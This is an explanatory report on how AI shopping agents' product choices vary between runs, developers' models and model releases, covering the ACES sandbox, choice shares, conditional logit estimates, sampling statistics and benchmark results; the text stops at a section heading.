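# How AI Shopping Agents' Choices Vary Between Runs, Models and Model Releases

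## What is measured when an AI agent shops

An AI shopping agent is a language model with tools for reading a shop's page or data feed. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the agent searches, compares products and selects one for the user. Anthropic's *Building commerce agents with Claude* names Shopify and Priceline among the companies whose agents already let customers find, compare and buy things this way.

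Researchers study these agents by showing a model the same products many times and counting what it picks. The counts interest sellers because an agent that serves millions of people could shift many sales by picking one brand more often than another. But a model's output varies randomly between trials, different developers' models differ, and developers keep replacing their models, so a pattern found in one test may not hold when the test is repeated or the model changes.

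In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) gave three models the same eight fitness watches and the same instructions, 1,000 times each. In the October 2025 version of the paper, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 selected the Fitbit Inspire in 45% of trials, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each selected it in only about 25%. Testing one model therefore doesn't show how strongly AI agents in general favour a product. All three models did pick the Fitbit Inspire at least about twice as often as the 12.5% expected from random choice, but the evidence covers only one prompt, one set of watches and three models from 2025.

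A *run* is one trial, in which the agent sees one set of products and makes one choice. The *assortment* is the fixed set of products it can choose from. If an agent makes N runs on an assortment and selects a product in n of them, that product's *choice share* is n/N. The *modal product* is the one with the largest choice share. Allouah and colleagues call this fraction a market share in their paper. A poster of the same title by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues defines market share as the fraction of times the agent selects a product across experiments with shuffled positions. "Choice share" is the safer name because the experiments involve no actual purchases.

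### How a shopping agent reaches a choice

A human shopper opens a browser, visits a shop, types a search, looks through the ranked results, perhaps opens a few, and pays. In their slides on the study, Allouah and colleagues show an agent taking over all of these steps after the user's first message. Software around the model captures a screenshot of the page, or fetches the product data as text, and passes it to the model with written instructions. The model replies with text, which can include a tool call, a short structured command such as "add this product to the cart" that the software then carries out.

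The model receives the products as input and chooses one by generating a tool call that names it. Models usually generate text by drawing each word or word fragment from a probability distribution, so a model can choose different products from the same page on different runs.

Few companies use their own model for this step. Nearly all the prominent agents surveyed in the *2025 AI Agent Index* rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so agents from different companies may use the same model to pick products. They may still choose differently, because companies add their own instructions, memory and search tools.

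### The ACES sandbox

Allouah and colleagues built ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator) to study the choice step on its own. It pairs a shopping agent with a mock online shop in which the researchers control every detail. They stocked the shop with eight Amazon listings in each of eight categories: toothpaste, toilet paper, staplers, desk lamps, mousepads, phone covers, fitness watches and washing machines. The shop displays each category's listings in two rows of four.

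At the start of a run, the software opens the shop and takes a screenshot of the grid. It sends the model the screenshot with a prompt that describes a shopper who has stated no particular requirements. The prompt includes instructions to "use your best judgment about what would work well for a typical person", to examine every product, and to explain the criteria and assumptions before selecting a product through an add-to-cart function. The run ends after the software records the selection.

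To measure choice shares, the researchers ran each model 1,000 times per category, changing only the products' positions between runs and keeping prices, ratings and titles fixed. Models select from some places on the page more often than from others, so a product that always sat in a good place would get part of its share from the layout. Shuffling spreads that advantage evenly over all eight products.

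To measure the effects of individual features, the researchers ran a different experiment with 500 randomised scenarios per category. They shuffled the positions again and also altered the listings. They multiplied each price by a random factor, which fell between 0.74 and 1.35 for about two thirds of listings. They moved each rating up or down by as much as 80% of its distance from five stars, so a 4.5 could become anything from 4.1 to 4.9, and they varied the review counts even more widely. They also assigned badges at random, giving "Sponsored" to between one and four listings, "Overall Pick" to one of the unsponsored listings, and a low-stock notice to a listing with neither. Random assignment separates the effects of these features, which cannot be separated using sales records alone because a low price, a good rating and a high place on the page often go together in a real shop.

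The researchers then fitted a conditional logit, a statistical model that gives every product on the page a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The score is a sum:

score = position effect + badge effects + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews) + product effect

The product effect absorbs whatever stays constant about a listing, such as its brand and picture. The probability that the agent chooses product j is

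P(j) = exp(score of j) ÷ the sum of exp(score) over all eight products

GPT-4.1's rating coefficient (b) is 8.3 in the October 2025 version, so an extra 0.1 stars adds 0.83 to a product's score. This multiplies the product's odds of selection by exp(0.83), or about 2.3, which raises a 10% chance of selection to about 20%. The coefficients also give a price equivalent, which is the price change that exactly offsets another change. GPT-4.1's price coefficient (a) is −1.612, so a seller who gained the 0.1 stars could multiply the price by exp(0.83 ÷ 1.612), a rise of about 67%, and keep the original chance of selection. That rise is near the edge of the range the experiment covered, since fewer than one in twenty of the randomised prices rose that much.

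ACES also includes tests that have a right answer. In some, the prompt sets a budget, a colour or a brand that only one listing satisfies. In others, the eight listings are identical except that one is slightly cheaper or has a slightly higher rating. When one listing was 1% cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it in about 9% of trials, according to the October 2025 figures. The choice-share runs have no right answer, because no watch is the correct one for a shopper with no stated needs, so they can only be checked for whether the pattern of choices holds.

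In further experiments in the October version, the researchers gave the models a ranked list of product data, without images, instead of a web page. Position effects persisted, so they do not arise only from how a model reads a screenshot.

The ACES paper has changed as new models came out, so every figure from it needs a date. The first version is dated August 4, 2025. The October 13, 2025 version reports mainly on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with feature experiments run in early August and repeated in late September. A December 2025 version adds Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, the successors available on December 1. The same three models appear on the poster. None of these versions covers a model from 2026.

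### What counts as the same result

A replication test changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. A run-to-run comparison repeats the trial with the same model, prompt and assortment. Each run yields only one product, so comparing the products' shares of choices requires two batches of runs, which will differ a little from sampling noise alone. A model-to-model comparison substitutes another developer's model, and a release-to-release comparison substitutes a later version from the same developer. The ACES researchers made a release-to-release comparison when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release while they were writing their paper, and the most frequently chosen product changed in several categories.

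"The same result" can mean four things in any of these comparisons:

- Same modal product: the product with the largest choice share in one test also has the largest share in the other.
- Same shares: the choice share of every product agrees, within the margin that sampling noise would produce.
- Same direction of effect: a feature, such as a badge or a lower price, raises the chance of selection in both tests or lowers it in both.
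- Same size of effect: the feature changes the score by the same amount in both tests, again within sampling noise.

The modal product, the one selected most often, is the easiest of these to report, but it can hide a large change or exaggerate a small one. Suppose a model selects watch A in 45% of runs and watch B in 20%, and after an update the figures are 26% and 24%. Watch A is still the modal product, but its seller has lost more than two fifths of its selections. If the figures instead went from 26% and 25% to 25% and 26%, the modal product would change even though each watch's share moved by only one percentage point.

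Models with the same purchase shares can still differ in what affects their choices. Suppose two models choose among eight identical products in a grid, and one always picks the top left product while the other always picks the bottom right. If the researcher shuffles the positions over many runs, every product gets a share of about 12.5% under both models, even though their position effects are opposite. On a real page that does not shuffle products, a seller in the top left corner would win every purchase by the first model and none by the second.

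How strict a standard to apply depends on the decision. A seller who wonders whether a "Sponsored" badge makes agents less likely to choose a product needs to know only the direction of the effect, but one deciding how much to pay for a better position needs to know its size. In the October 2025 estimates, all three models selected more often from the top row than from the bottom row, so the direction replicates across developers. However, the size of the effect varied, with the move up offsetting a price rise of about 113% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

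### Limits of the design

In ACES, the agent makes a single decision from a single screen. It opens no product-detail pages and, according to the authors' slides, does not read reviews, scroll, or go back and forth between products. Allouah and colleagues defend this as a first approximation that gives a clean measurement, because agents often failed at long web tasks and a failure to scroll would have looked like a choice. That is reasonable for a study of position and badges, but it does not show how much the shares would change if the agent could read information from detail pages, such as dimensions or return terms.

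The October version also leaves out reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. The researchers excluded them because they wanted models of roughly equal capability and argued that shoppers would not accept the delay. Their prompt did make the models write out their reasons before choosing, but the results may not apply to agents that run with reasoning switched on.

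No human shoppers went through the same pages, so it is unknown whether a 45% share for one watch is more concentrated than people's choices would have been. The lack of human data matters less for replication, since comparing a model with itself, a rival or a successor doesn't require it.

Using results from one assortment to predict choices in another requires an extra assumption. The conditional logit assumes that removing a product doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two others. This tends to fail when products are very similar. For example, a second black stapler will probably draw more choices away from the first black stapler than from a pink one.

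Choice shares are only a rough guide to sales. Allouah and colleagues offer them as a proxy for what market share would be if agents made every purchase. The two would match only if every buyer also used the same model, made the same open-ended request and faced the same eight listings in shuffled order. Real users often say what they want, which changes the choices considerably. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to ignore position and prioritise price, its price coefficient went from −1.586 to −9.243 in the October 2025 version of the paper. Real shops also rank their listings. By the October estimates, Claude Sonnet 4 would select one of eight identical products 4.5% of the time if it were in the bottom right corner and more than 20% of the time if it were in the middle of the top row, so a product's share on an actual page could differ greatly from its average over shuffled pages.

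## Measuring how much one model varies from run to run

Claude Sonnet 4 picked the Fitbit Inspire 45% of the time. This could be because its choice varies between runs on every page, or because it nearly always picks the Fitbit when it is in a good position and rarely otherwise. A repeatability test therefore needs to measure both the size of the variation and its source.

### Sources of variation

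Before each draw of a word or word fragment, called a token, the model gives every candidate a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(score of i ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all tokens

T is the *temperature*, which many providers let the customer set. A lower temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, they have about 69% and 31% at 0.5, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the first token approaches 100%. Setting the temperature to zero makes a test more repeatable, but it hides how strong the model's preference was, because a 51% preference and a 99% preference both become 100%.

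Because the ACES prompt asks the model to give its reasons before its choice, random sampling early in the explanation may determine which product it picks. An explanation that opens with battery life may lead to a different watch from one that opens with price.

The software uses a sampling seed to generate its random draws, and some providers accept a seed with each request. But a provider may ignore the seed or promise only to try to use it. Even when the provider does use it, the seed fixes only the draws, so the same draw can select a different token if the probabilities change slightly between runs.

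The scores a model gives to possible next tokens can vary slightly between runs, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first and then the 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in September 2025 that nearly all hosted language models give varying results mainly because the load on the servers, and therefore the batch size, keeps changing (quoted in Willison, 2025). Even at temperature zero, a rounding difference can decide which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher, and all the text after that point may differ.

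The lab released code that keeps the calculation the same at any batch size, and used it to run a small open model, Qwen3-8B, deterministically. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a blog post by a company that offers AI code editing, reports that full determinism adds about 34% overhead, and that 1,000 identical runs without it produced 80 different outputs. These are a vendor's figures, and 80 differently worded explanations could all end with the agent putting the same watch in the cart. A researcher who rents a commercial model can't install the fix, but can spread the runs over several days so that one busy hour doesn't affect the whole batch.

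The page is another source of variation. Shops re-rank their listings, sell advertising slots and change prices.

Longer tasks give the agent more chances to act differently from one run to the next. If an agent has a 95% chance of repeating each action, it repeats a ten-step path about 60% of the time and a twenty-step path about 36% of the time. Different paths can still lead to the same product, so agreement on products may be higher than these figures. In conversational tests, the customer can vary as well. In *RealWorldShop* (2026), a benchmark for conversational shopping agents, a language model plays the customer for up to 30 turns, so two runs of the same task may contain different questions and answers.

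*Agentic Commerce World* (2026) avoids that problem by making every other party in its simulated market deterministic. However, it runs each of its ten models only once per task (2,000 runs on 200 tasks and 600 on another 60), so its results don't show whether a model would do the same thing again.

### Separating sampling from layout

The law of total variance splits the variation in a model's choices into a part that comes from the model's own random draws and a part that comes from the page. Let Y equal 1 when the agent picks product A and 0 when it picks anything else, and let p(L) be its chance of picking A on layout L. Then

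variance of Y = the average of p(L) × (1 − p(L)) + the variance of p(L)

The average measures how much the choice varies while the page stays the same, so it is the part due to sampling. The variance of p(L) is the part due to layout.

Suppose an agent picks A 90% of the time on one layout and 10% of the time on another, and each layout appears in half of the runs. The pooled share is 50%, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The sampling variance on either layout is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The agent's chance of picking A on each layout differs from the pooled share by 0.4, so the difference between layouts adds 0.4² = 0.16, or 64% of the total variance.

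An agent that picks A half the time on both layouts also has a pooled share of 50% and a total variance of 0.25, but all of its variance comes from sampling. If a test shuffles the page for every run and reports only the pooled share, these two agents look the same.

Running each layout twice separates the variance due to sampling from the variance due to layout. The probability that exactly one of two runs on the same page picks A is 2 × p(L) × (1 − p(L)), so half the rate at which paired runs differ estimates the sampling part. For the 90/10 agent, the two runs differ on 18% of pages, so sampling accounts for 0.09 of the total variance of 0.25 and layout for the other 0.16. For the agent that picks A half the time on every layout, the two runs differ on 50% of pages, so sampling accounts for the full 0.25.

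The ACES choice shares can't be split this way because the software reshuffled the products for each run. Eight products can be arranged in 40,320 ways, so 1,000 random shuffles would contain only about 12 pairs with the same arrangement.

The position effects that Allouah and colleagues estimated can be used to gauge indirectly how much of the variation comes from page layout and how much from sampling. For eight identical products, their October 2025 coefficients for Claude Sonnet 4 imply a chance of selection of about 3% in the bottom left corner and 27% in the second place of the top row. Layout then accounts for about 0.007 of the 0.109 total variance in whether any one product is chosen, or 6%. By this estimate, most of the variation comes from sampling, even though moving a product across the page can raise its chance about eightfold. Layout's true share could be larger, because the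 conditional logit used for these estimates counts any effect missing from its formula as chance, including any effect of which products sit side by side.

### How precise a choice share is

When each run uses a freshly shuffled page, the standard error of a choice share s from n runs is

standard error = √(s × (1 − s) ÷ n)

About 95% of the time, the measured share falls within two standard errors of the share that endless runs would give. The formula fails for a product the agent never picks, because it gives a standard error of zero. By a common rule, the upper limit for such a product's share after n runs is about 3 ÷ n. None of the three models in ACES picked the Amazon Basics or Arrow stapler, but with 1,000 runs, each model's true share for either could still be as high as 0.3%.

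| Runs | Standard error of a 45% share | Approximate 95% range | Upper limit for a product never picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.0 points | 31% to 59% | 6% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 38% to 52% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 42% to 48% | 0.3% |

Comparing two batches takes more runs than measuring one, since both shares contain noise. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of runs needed in each batch is about

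n = 7.85 × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] ÷ (s₁ − s₂)²

Each batch needs about 1,250 runs to tell 25% from 30%, but only about 85 to tell 25% from 45%. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

In the ACES paper, Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the title of one product in each category, then ran each of three shopping agents 200 times with the original title and 200 times with the new one. The product's share of selections showed no statistically significant change in three quarters of the 24 combinations of agent and category. In the other quarter, it rose by 9 to almost 24 percentage points. But a comparison of two independent batches of 200 runs would fail to detect a rise from 25% to 35% about two times in five, so some of the rewrites without a significant result may still have had a commercially useful effect.

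The researchers made the comparison more precise by using the same 200 shuffled layouts before and after. If the analysis compares the runs page by page, reusing the layouts removes the noise from layout and, for the 90/10 agent, cuts the standard error of the difference from 5 points to 3.

Checking many products also produces false alarms. Eight categories with eight products each give 64 shares to compare. At the usual 5% threshold, about three of them will seem to have changed between two batches from the same model.

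### Comparing whole sets of shares

One way around the 64 separate tests is to reduce each category to a single number. The *total variation distance* between two sets of choice shares p and q is

TV = ½ × the sum of |pⱼ − qⱼ| over all products

The distance equals the fraction of selections that would have to move to turn one set of shares into the other. If three products have shares of 45%, 30% and 25% in one batch and 35%, 35% and 30% in another, the first product loses 10 points and the other two gain 5 each. So 10% of selections would have to move, and the distance is 0.10. A distance of 0 means the shares are identical, and 1 means the two batches have no product in common.

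Two batches from an unchanged model will almost never have a distance of exactly 0, because the absolute values turn every random difference into a positive one. For batches of n runs each, the expected distance from noise alone is roughly

noise floor = the sum of √(pⱼ × (1 − pⱼ) ÷ (π × n)) over all products

For eight products chosen equally often, the floor is about 0.05 with 1,000 runs per batch, 0.11 with 200 and 0.21 with 50. A researcher who ran two batches of 50 could conclude that a fifth of choices had shifted when the model had not changed. The floor is lower when choices are concentrated. If an agent picks one product 90% of the time and another 10%, the floor is about 0.01 with 1,000 runs per batch and 0.05 with 50. Each comparison needs its own floor, and a table of raw distances from tests of different sizes can be misleading.

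The floor is also only an average, and two batches from the same model will exceed it about half the time. A permutation test gives a proper limit. The researcher pools the runs from both batches, splits them at random into two new batches of the original sizes, calculates the distance again, and repeats this several thousand times. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the random ones, a real change is likely. When layouts repeat across runs, each split should keep all the runs on one page together.

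### Why more runs do not replace more pages or products

The standard errors in the table assume that every run brings a new page. If the researcher repeats a few pages many times, the errors are larger. With K randomly chosen layouts and m runs on each, the variance of the pooled share is

layout part ÷ K + sampling part ÷ (K × m)

For the 90/10 agent, 1,000 runs on 1,000 fresh layouts give a standard error of 1.6 points. If the researcher instead runs ten layouts 100 times each, the standard error is 12.7 points, because repeating a layout reduces only the part of the error that comes from sampling. Five hundred layouts with two runs each give a standard error of 2.0 points, which is only slightly larger than with 1,000 layouts, and the repeated runs let the researcher separate sampling variation from layout variation. Two runs per page is therefore a sensible default for a test of repeatability.

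The same reasoning applies to products and categories. A thousand runs on one page of eight fitness watches show a lot about how a model chooses among those watches, but very little about how it would choose among eight others. Suppose the most frequently chosen product's share averages 40% across eight categories, with a standard deviation of 15 points between categories. The standard error of that average is 15 ÷ √8, or about 5.3 points. With so few categories, the 95% range extends about 2.4 standard errors each way, from roughly 27% to 53%. Narrowing that range much would require more categories, because even a million more runs in each existing category would barely change it.

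Researchers allow for this by clustering their errors, which means treating all the runs that share a page or an assortment as one group. The simplest way is to calculate one figure per group and analyze those figures. Another is the cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole groups at random, with replacement, and repeats the analysis each time to see how much the result varies. The right group depends on the claim, so a claim about these eight watches needs clustering by layout, if layouts repeat, while a claim about what agents do with products in general needs clustering by category. Eight categories are few for either method, so the researcher should also report each category's result separately.

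The ACES estimate of Claude Sonnet 4's preference for the top row is 1.224, with a standard error of 0.046. It is based on thousands of pages but only eight assortments. The average is precise for those eight, but a seller cannot infer from the small standard error how strong the preference would be in a different assortment.

### What repeated tests have found

The largest published test with repeated runs, the Visa Agentic Commerce Benchmark, measures whether models pass or fail shopping scenarios. Visa released it in November 2026, after giving 22 models three attempts at each of 15 scenarios, or 990 runs in all. To pass, a model had to uncover all of a simulated customer's requirements through conversation and then buy a suitable product, or buy nothing if nothing suited. The models passed 57.2% of runs, but passed all three attempts at a scenario only 34.2% of the time. UDN's *Visa 首創「AI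 智慧購物評測」 測試通過率平均僅有五成*, a Taiwanese news report, gives slightly lower figures of 56.6% and 33%.

The rate for passing all three attempts would also have been 57.2% if every model had been perfectly consistent, and about 19% (0.572³) if every attempt had been independent with the same chance of success. The actual figure lies between these because some models are better and some scenarios are easier. Visa's two percentages also imply that in at least about a third of model-scenario pairs, the model passed some attempts and failed others.

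This is a lot of inconsistency, but it isn't a measure of how often a model picks the same product. A model could pass twice with two different televisions, or fail three times with the same one. The scores for single models are also imprecise. The best model passed 82.2% of its 45 attempts, with a standard error of 5.7 points even before accounting for any clustering by scenario. Visa sells services for AI-assisted payments and has an interest in showing that such agents need more work, though its figures also reflect poorly on the industry it hopes to serve.

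Allouah and colleagues came closer to a repeat test of product choice by rerunning their August 2025 feature experiments in late September. The coefficients for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Claude's top-row coefficient rose from 1.224 to 1.250, well within sampling noise. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 0.344 to 0.659, a difference of more than five standard errors, so run-to-run sampling probably doesn't explain it. The paper compares only the coefficients. If both rounds used the same pages, matching the two choices on each page would show how often a model picked the same product twice.

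### Failed and missing runs

These calculations assume that every run ends with a recorded choice, but some runs crash, time out or end with the agent declining to buy. Dropping those runs biases the shares if the chance of failure depends on which product the agent would have chosen. Suppose an agent would pick product A in half of its runs, but a symbol in A's title breaks the add-to-cart command in a fifth of those. Out of 100 runs, 40 end with A and 50 with something else, so A's share of the completed runs is 44% instead of 50%.

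The feature experiments in ACES should have produced 4,000 choice sets per model. The August estimates use 3,756 for Claude Sonnet 4 (a loss of 6.1%), 3,931 for GPT-4.1 (1.7%) and 3,953 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (1.2%). The tables don't explain these losses, but they don't look like random outages, because each model lost almost the same number in September (253, 74 and 51, respectively). When the researchers gave the models a text list instead of a screenshot, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 lost no choice sets, which suggests that the problem lay in the screenshot or the add-to-cart step. Gemini 2.5 Flash's missing choice sets rose from 51 to 291 when the researchers instructed it to ignore position and told it that the user was price sensitive.

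A researcher can put limits on the possible bias without knowing why runs failed. If a fraction m of runs has no recorded choice, and a product has share s among the rest, its share with every run completed would lie between

s × (1 − m) and s × (1 − m) + m

The product's share is lowest if the agent would have chosen it in none of the missing runs, and highest if the agent would have chosen it in all of them. For a 45% share with 6.1% of runs missing, these limits are about 42% and 48%. That range is about as wide as the 95% sampling range for 1,000 runs, but unlike the sampling range, it does not shrink with more runs.

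In longer tasks, a much larger fraction of runs can be missing, and that fraction can depend on how a model shops. *EComAgentBench* (2026), a test in which agents have 100 steps to find a product that meets partly hidden requirements, found that Anthropic's Opus finished only 84.6% of tasks. Opus was one of the models that made 15 to 17 searches and seldom asked the user anything. OpenAI's GPT models asked questions almost immediately and nearly always finished. If a researcher dropped the unfinished runs, Opus's shares would probably come mostly from tasks that took little searching, while the GPT models' shares would come from nearly all tasks. Part of any difference between their shares would then come from the difference in tasks.

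In Visa's benchmark, 54% of failed runs still ended with the AI making a purchase. These runs made up about 23% of the total. A study of whether agents serve their users should count them as failures, but a study of market share must count them as sales, because the seller gains a sale whether or not the product suited the customer.

The log therefore needs to record how each run ended as well as what the agent bought. *RealWorldShop* separates conversations that reach a purchase decision, those the customer abandons, and those that reach the 30-turn limit. A choice test could use similar labels and add technical errors and timeouts. *Agentic Commerce World* limits each request to 240 seconds, and with any such limit a slow server can leave a run with no recorded choice.

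The researcher should also decide how to handle retries before starting. If the software repeats each failed run until it succeeds, the data will contain 1,000 choices and no sign of the failures, but the choices that tend to cause failures will be underrepresented. It is safer to keep the first attempt and count "no purchase" as a ninth outcome alongside the eight products. The shares then add up to 100% of the runs started, and a rise in failures shows up in the total variation distance.

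## Comparing different developers' models on the same products

When a researcher replaces one developer's model with another's, the new provider may resize screenshots differently, expect tool calls in a different format or set a different default temperature. ACES limits these differences by sending every request through one software library, giving every model the same add-to-cart tool and leaving reasoning modes off.

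### Procedure

A model-to-model comparison takes five steps:

1. Generate the shuffled pages once, save them, and show the same pages to every model.
2. Use the same prompt, tools and reasoning setting for each model, and record the temperature.
3. Run each model twice on each page.
4. Compare the modal products and the choice shares, and check whether the total variation distance between the models exceeds the noise floor.
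5. On a second set of pages with randomised prices, ratings and badges, estimate the effect of each feature separately for each model.

The paired runs show how much disagreement between two models is due to chance. Suppose model A repeats its own choice on 60% of pages and model B repeats its own on 70%. Even with the closest possible underlying preferences, they would match on only about √(0.6 × 0.7), or 65%, of pages. A seller can therefore treat them as nearly interchangeable for that assortment if they match on 62% of pages, but not if they match on 30%. Without the repeated runs, a researcher might conclude from a 62% match that the models' preferences differ on more than a third of purchases.

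### Differences in choice shares

The total variation distance between two models is at least the gap between their shares for any single product. In the October 2025 ACES results, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire 45% of the time, and the other two models each chose it about 25% of the time. Claude's distance from each of them is therefore at least about 0.20, well above the noise floor of about 0.05.

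GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the Fitbit about equally often, but they could still disagree on the other seven watches, which together received 75% of each model's choices. The Fitbit shares don't show how each model divided those choices, so the distance between the two models could be anywhere from 0 to 0.75.

The three models rejected some of the same products, including the two staplers that none of them ever picked. A buyer's choice among these models would make no difference to the sellers of those staplers.

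Latent Space, a publication on AI engineering, has surveyed more recent models, including OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable. It asked for recommendations in 161 product categories and found 28 in which one product was the dominant first choice for every model. The models could name any product they knew of or found, rather than choosing from a fixed page. Anthropic's models tended to recommend Anthropic's Claude Code as a coding agent, and OpenAI's models tended to recommend OpenAI's Codex, although some GPT models recommended Claude. A test with products like staplers, which neither company sells, would miss this difference.

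### The conditional logit

Allouah and colleagues fitted the conditional logit separately to each model's choices because choice shares show that models differ but not which features cause the difference. For position, the logit's score has one coefficient for the top row, relative to the bottom row, and one for each of the first three columns, relative to the fourth. Price and the number of reviews enter as logarithms so that equal percentage changes count equally. For example, a price rise from $10 to $11 has the same effect as one from $100 to $110.

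The full formula also contains a random term, ε, so the value U of product j on page i is

Uᵢⱼ = scoreᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

The random term covers everything the score leaves out, including the model's random sampling. The agent picks the product with the highest U. If the random terms follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, this rule produces the earlier exponential formula for turning scores into probabilities.

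For a product with a small share, the price coefficient is roughly a price elasticity. Claude Sonnet 4's coefficient is −1.623, so a 1% price rise reduces such a product's selections by about 1.6%. The three models' coefficients range from about −1.6 to −2.2, similar to estimates for human shoppers choosing among brands.

Each model also tends to choose from a different part of the page. According to Columbia Business School, GPT-4.1 favours the left, Claude Sonnet 4 the centre and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right. The position coefficients imply that, with eight identical products, GPT-4.1 would pick the one in the top left corner 37% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 would pick that one only 11% of the time and would most often pick the second place in the top row, at 27%. Gemini 2.5 Flash would most often pick the third place, at 20%.

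Shuffling the listings averages out these differences, but on one fixed page, position alone would produce a total variation distance of about 0.36 between Claude Sonnet 4's and GPT-4.1's choices. A shop that ranks its listings in a fixed order could therefore see larger differences between models than those measured with shuffled listings.

### Why raw coefficients are not comparable

Claude Sonnet 4's top-row coefficient is 1.224 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's is 0.344. These coefficients alone don't show that the top row affects Claude's choices about 3.6 times as much as Gemini's.

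The data record only which product had the highest U. If a researcher doubled every term in the formula, including the random one, the agent would make exactly the same choices. To get a single answer, the statistical software fixes the spread of the random term at a standard value and measures everything else relative to it. If σ is the true spread of a model's random term, then

estimated coefficient = true coefficient ÷ σ

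If two models put the same weight on each feature but one has twice as much randomness in its choices, all of that model's estimated coefficients will be half as large. A low top-row coefficient could therefore mean that a model puts little weight on position, or that its choices are noisy.

The ACES estimates show that the models weigh features differently, whatever their noise levels. If two models differed only in noise, one model's coefficients would all be the same multiple of the other's. GPT-4.1's price coefficient is 0.99 times Claude Sonnet 4's, but the multiple is 0.85 for the top row, 1.69 for ratings and 1.78 for reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash's coefficient is 0.28 times Claude Sonnet 4's for the top row and 1.79 times for the "Overall Pick" badge.

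### Price equivalents

Dividing one coefficient by another removes σ, because it appears in both. Suppose a seller moves from the bottom row to the top row and multiplies the price by λ. If β_row and β_price are the model's coefficients for the top row and for the logarithm of price, the chance of selection stays the same when the two changes cancel:

β_row + β_price × ln(λ) = 0, so λ = exp(−β_row ÷ β_price)

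For Claude Sonnet 4, λ = exp(1.224 ÷ 1.623) = 2.13, a price rise of 113%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, λ = exp(0.344 ÷ 2.190) = 1.17, a rise of 17%.

The same calculation gives a price equivalent for every feature in the August 2025 data. A negative figure is how much a seller would have to cut the price to offset the feature.

| Change to a listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
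| Move from the bottom row to the top row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| Gain the "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Gain 0.1 stars | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Double the number of reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| Gain a "Sponsored" badge | −8% | −14% | −11% |
| Gain a low-stock notice | −5% | −6% | −15% |

The most sensitive model differs by factor. Claude Sonnet 4 has the highest price equivalent for the top row, GPT-4.1 for ratings and reviews, and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the platform's endorsement. For a seller who could afford only one improvement, the best choice depends on which model most of its buyers use.

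Some of the gaps in the table could be due to chance. If the errors in the two coefficients are independent, the 95% ranges for the top row are about 94% to 133% for Claude Sonnet 4, 75% to 109% for GPT-4.1 and 12% to 22% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini clearly differs from the other two, but the evidence that Claude and GPT-4.1 differ is weak. The low-stock figures for Claude and GPT-4.1 are also indistinguishable from zero.

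The largest values are extrapolations, since only about one in 170 of the random price changes in ACES reached a factor of 2.13. "Roughly double" is therefore a safer reading than 113%.

Price equivalents also depend on the kind of page a model sees. ACES included pages with eight listings that were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. The conditional logit would predict that GPT-4.1 picks the better listing about 25% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 20% and Claude Sonnet 4 19%. They actually picked it 85%, 100% and 71% of the time. When nothing else distinguishes the products, a tiny advantage can decide the choice. The order of the models also changes, because GPT-4.1 has the highest price equivalent for ratings but Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the better listing most often. Researchers can therefore compare price equivalents between models that saw the same kind of page, but shouldn't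 compare them across different kinds of page.

### Seventeen models and a human baseline

ACES covers only three developers in detail. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek in more than 80,000 trials. Its software, ABxLab, intercepts a web page and changes it before the agent sees it.

In each trial, the agent had two product pages open in separate browser tabs and had to add one product to the cart. The researchers used 50 pairs of products. Both products in a pair came from the same category, with ratings within 10 points on a 100-point scale and prices within 50% of each other. The researchers wrote ten short messages, such as "This product is a best seller!" and "This product is a limited edition", and placed each one on the first product, the second product or neither, which gave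 1,500 combinations. They repeated the experiment with pairs that had equal ratings, then with pairs that had equal ratings and prices, so that a strong response to one feature couldn't hide the response to another.

The researchers also recruited 30 people to make 50 choices each, which covered all 1,500 combinations. People were 4 percentage points more likely to choose a product if they viewed it first, 5 points if it had a higher rating, 9.4 points if it had a lower price and 9.9 points if it had a persuasive message. Among the agents, the effects of these features reached more than 90 points.

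This is strong evidence that some agents follow simple cues much more rigidly than a group of people does, but weaker evidence that they are more easily influenced than any one person. If half of a group always buys the cheaper product and the other half always buys the more expensive one, price has no average effect on the group's choices, even though it determines each person's choice. Thousands of trials with one model are more like asking one person repeatedly than asking a group.

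Randomness affects percentage points much as it affects raw coefficients. Cherep and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1 where they could, but used 1 for OpenAI's reasoning models. A higher temperature tends to make choices more random, which shrinks every effect towards zero. Some of the differences between developers in a test like this may therefore come from the temperature settings.

### Cues that look equally strong

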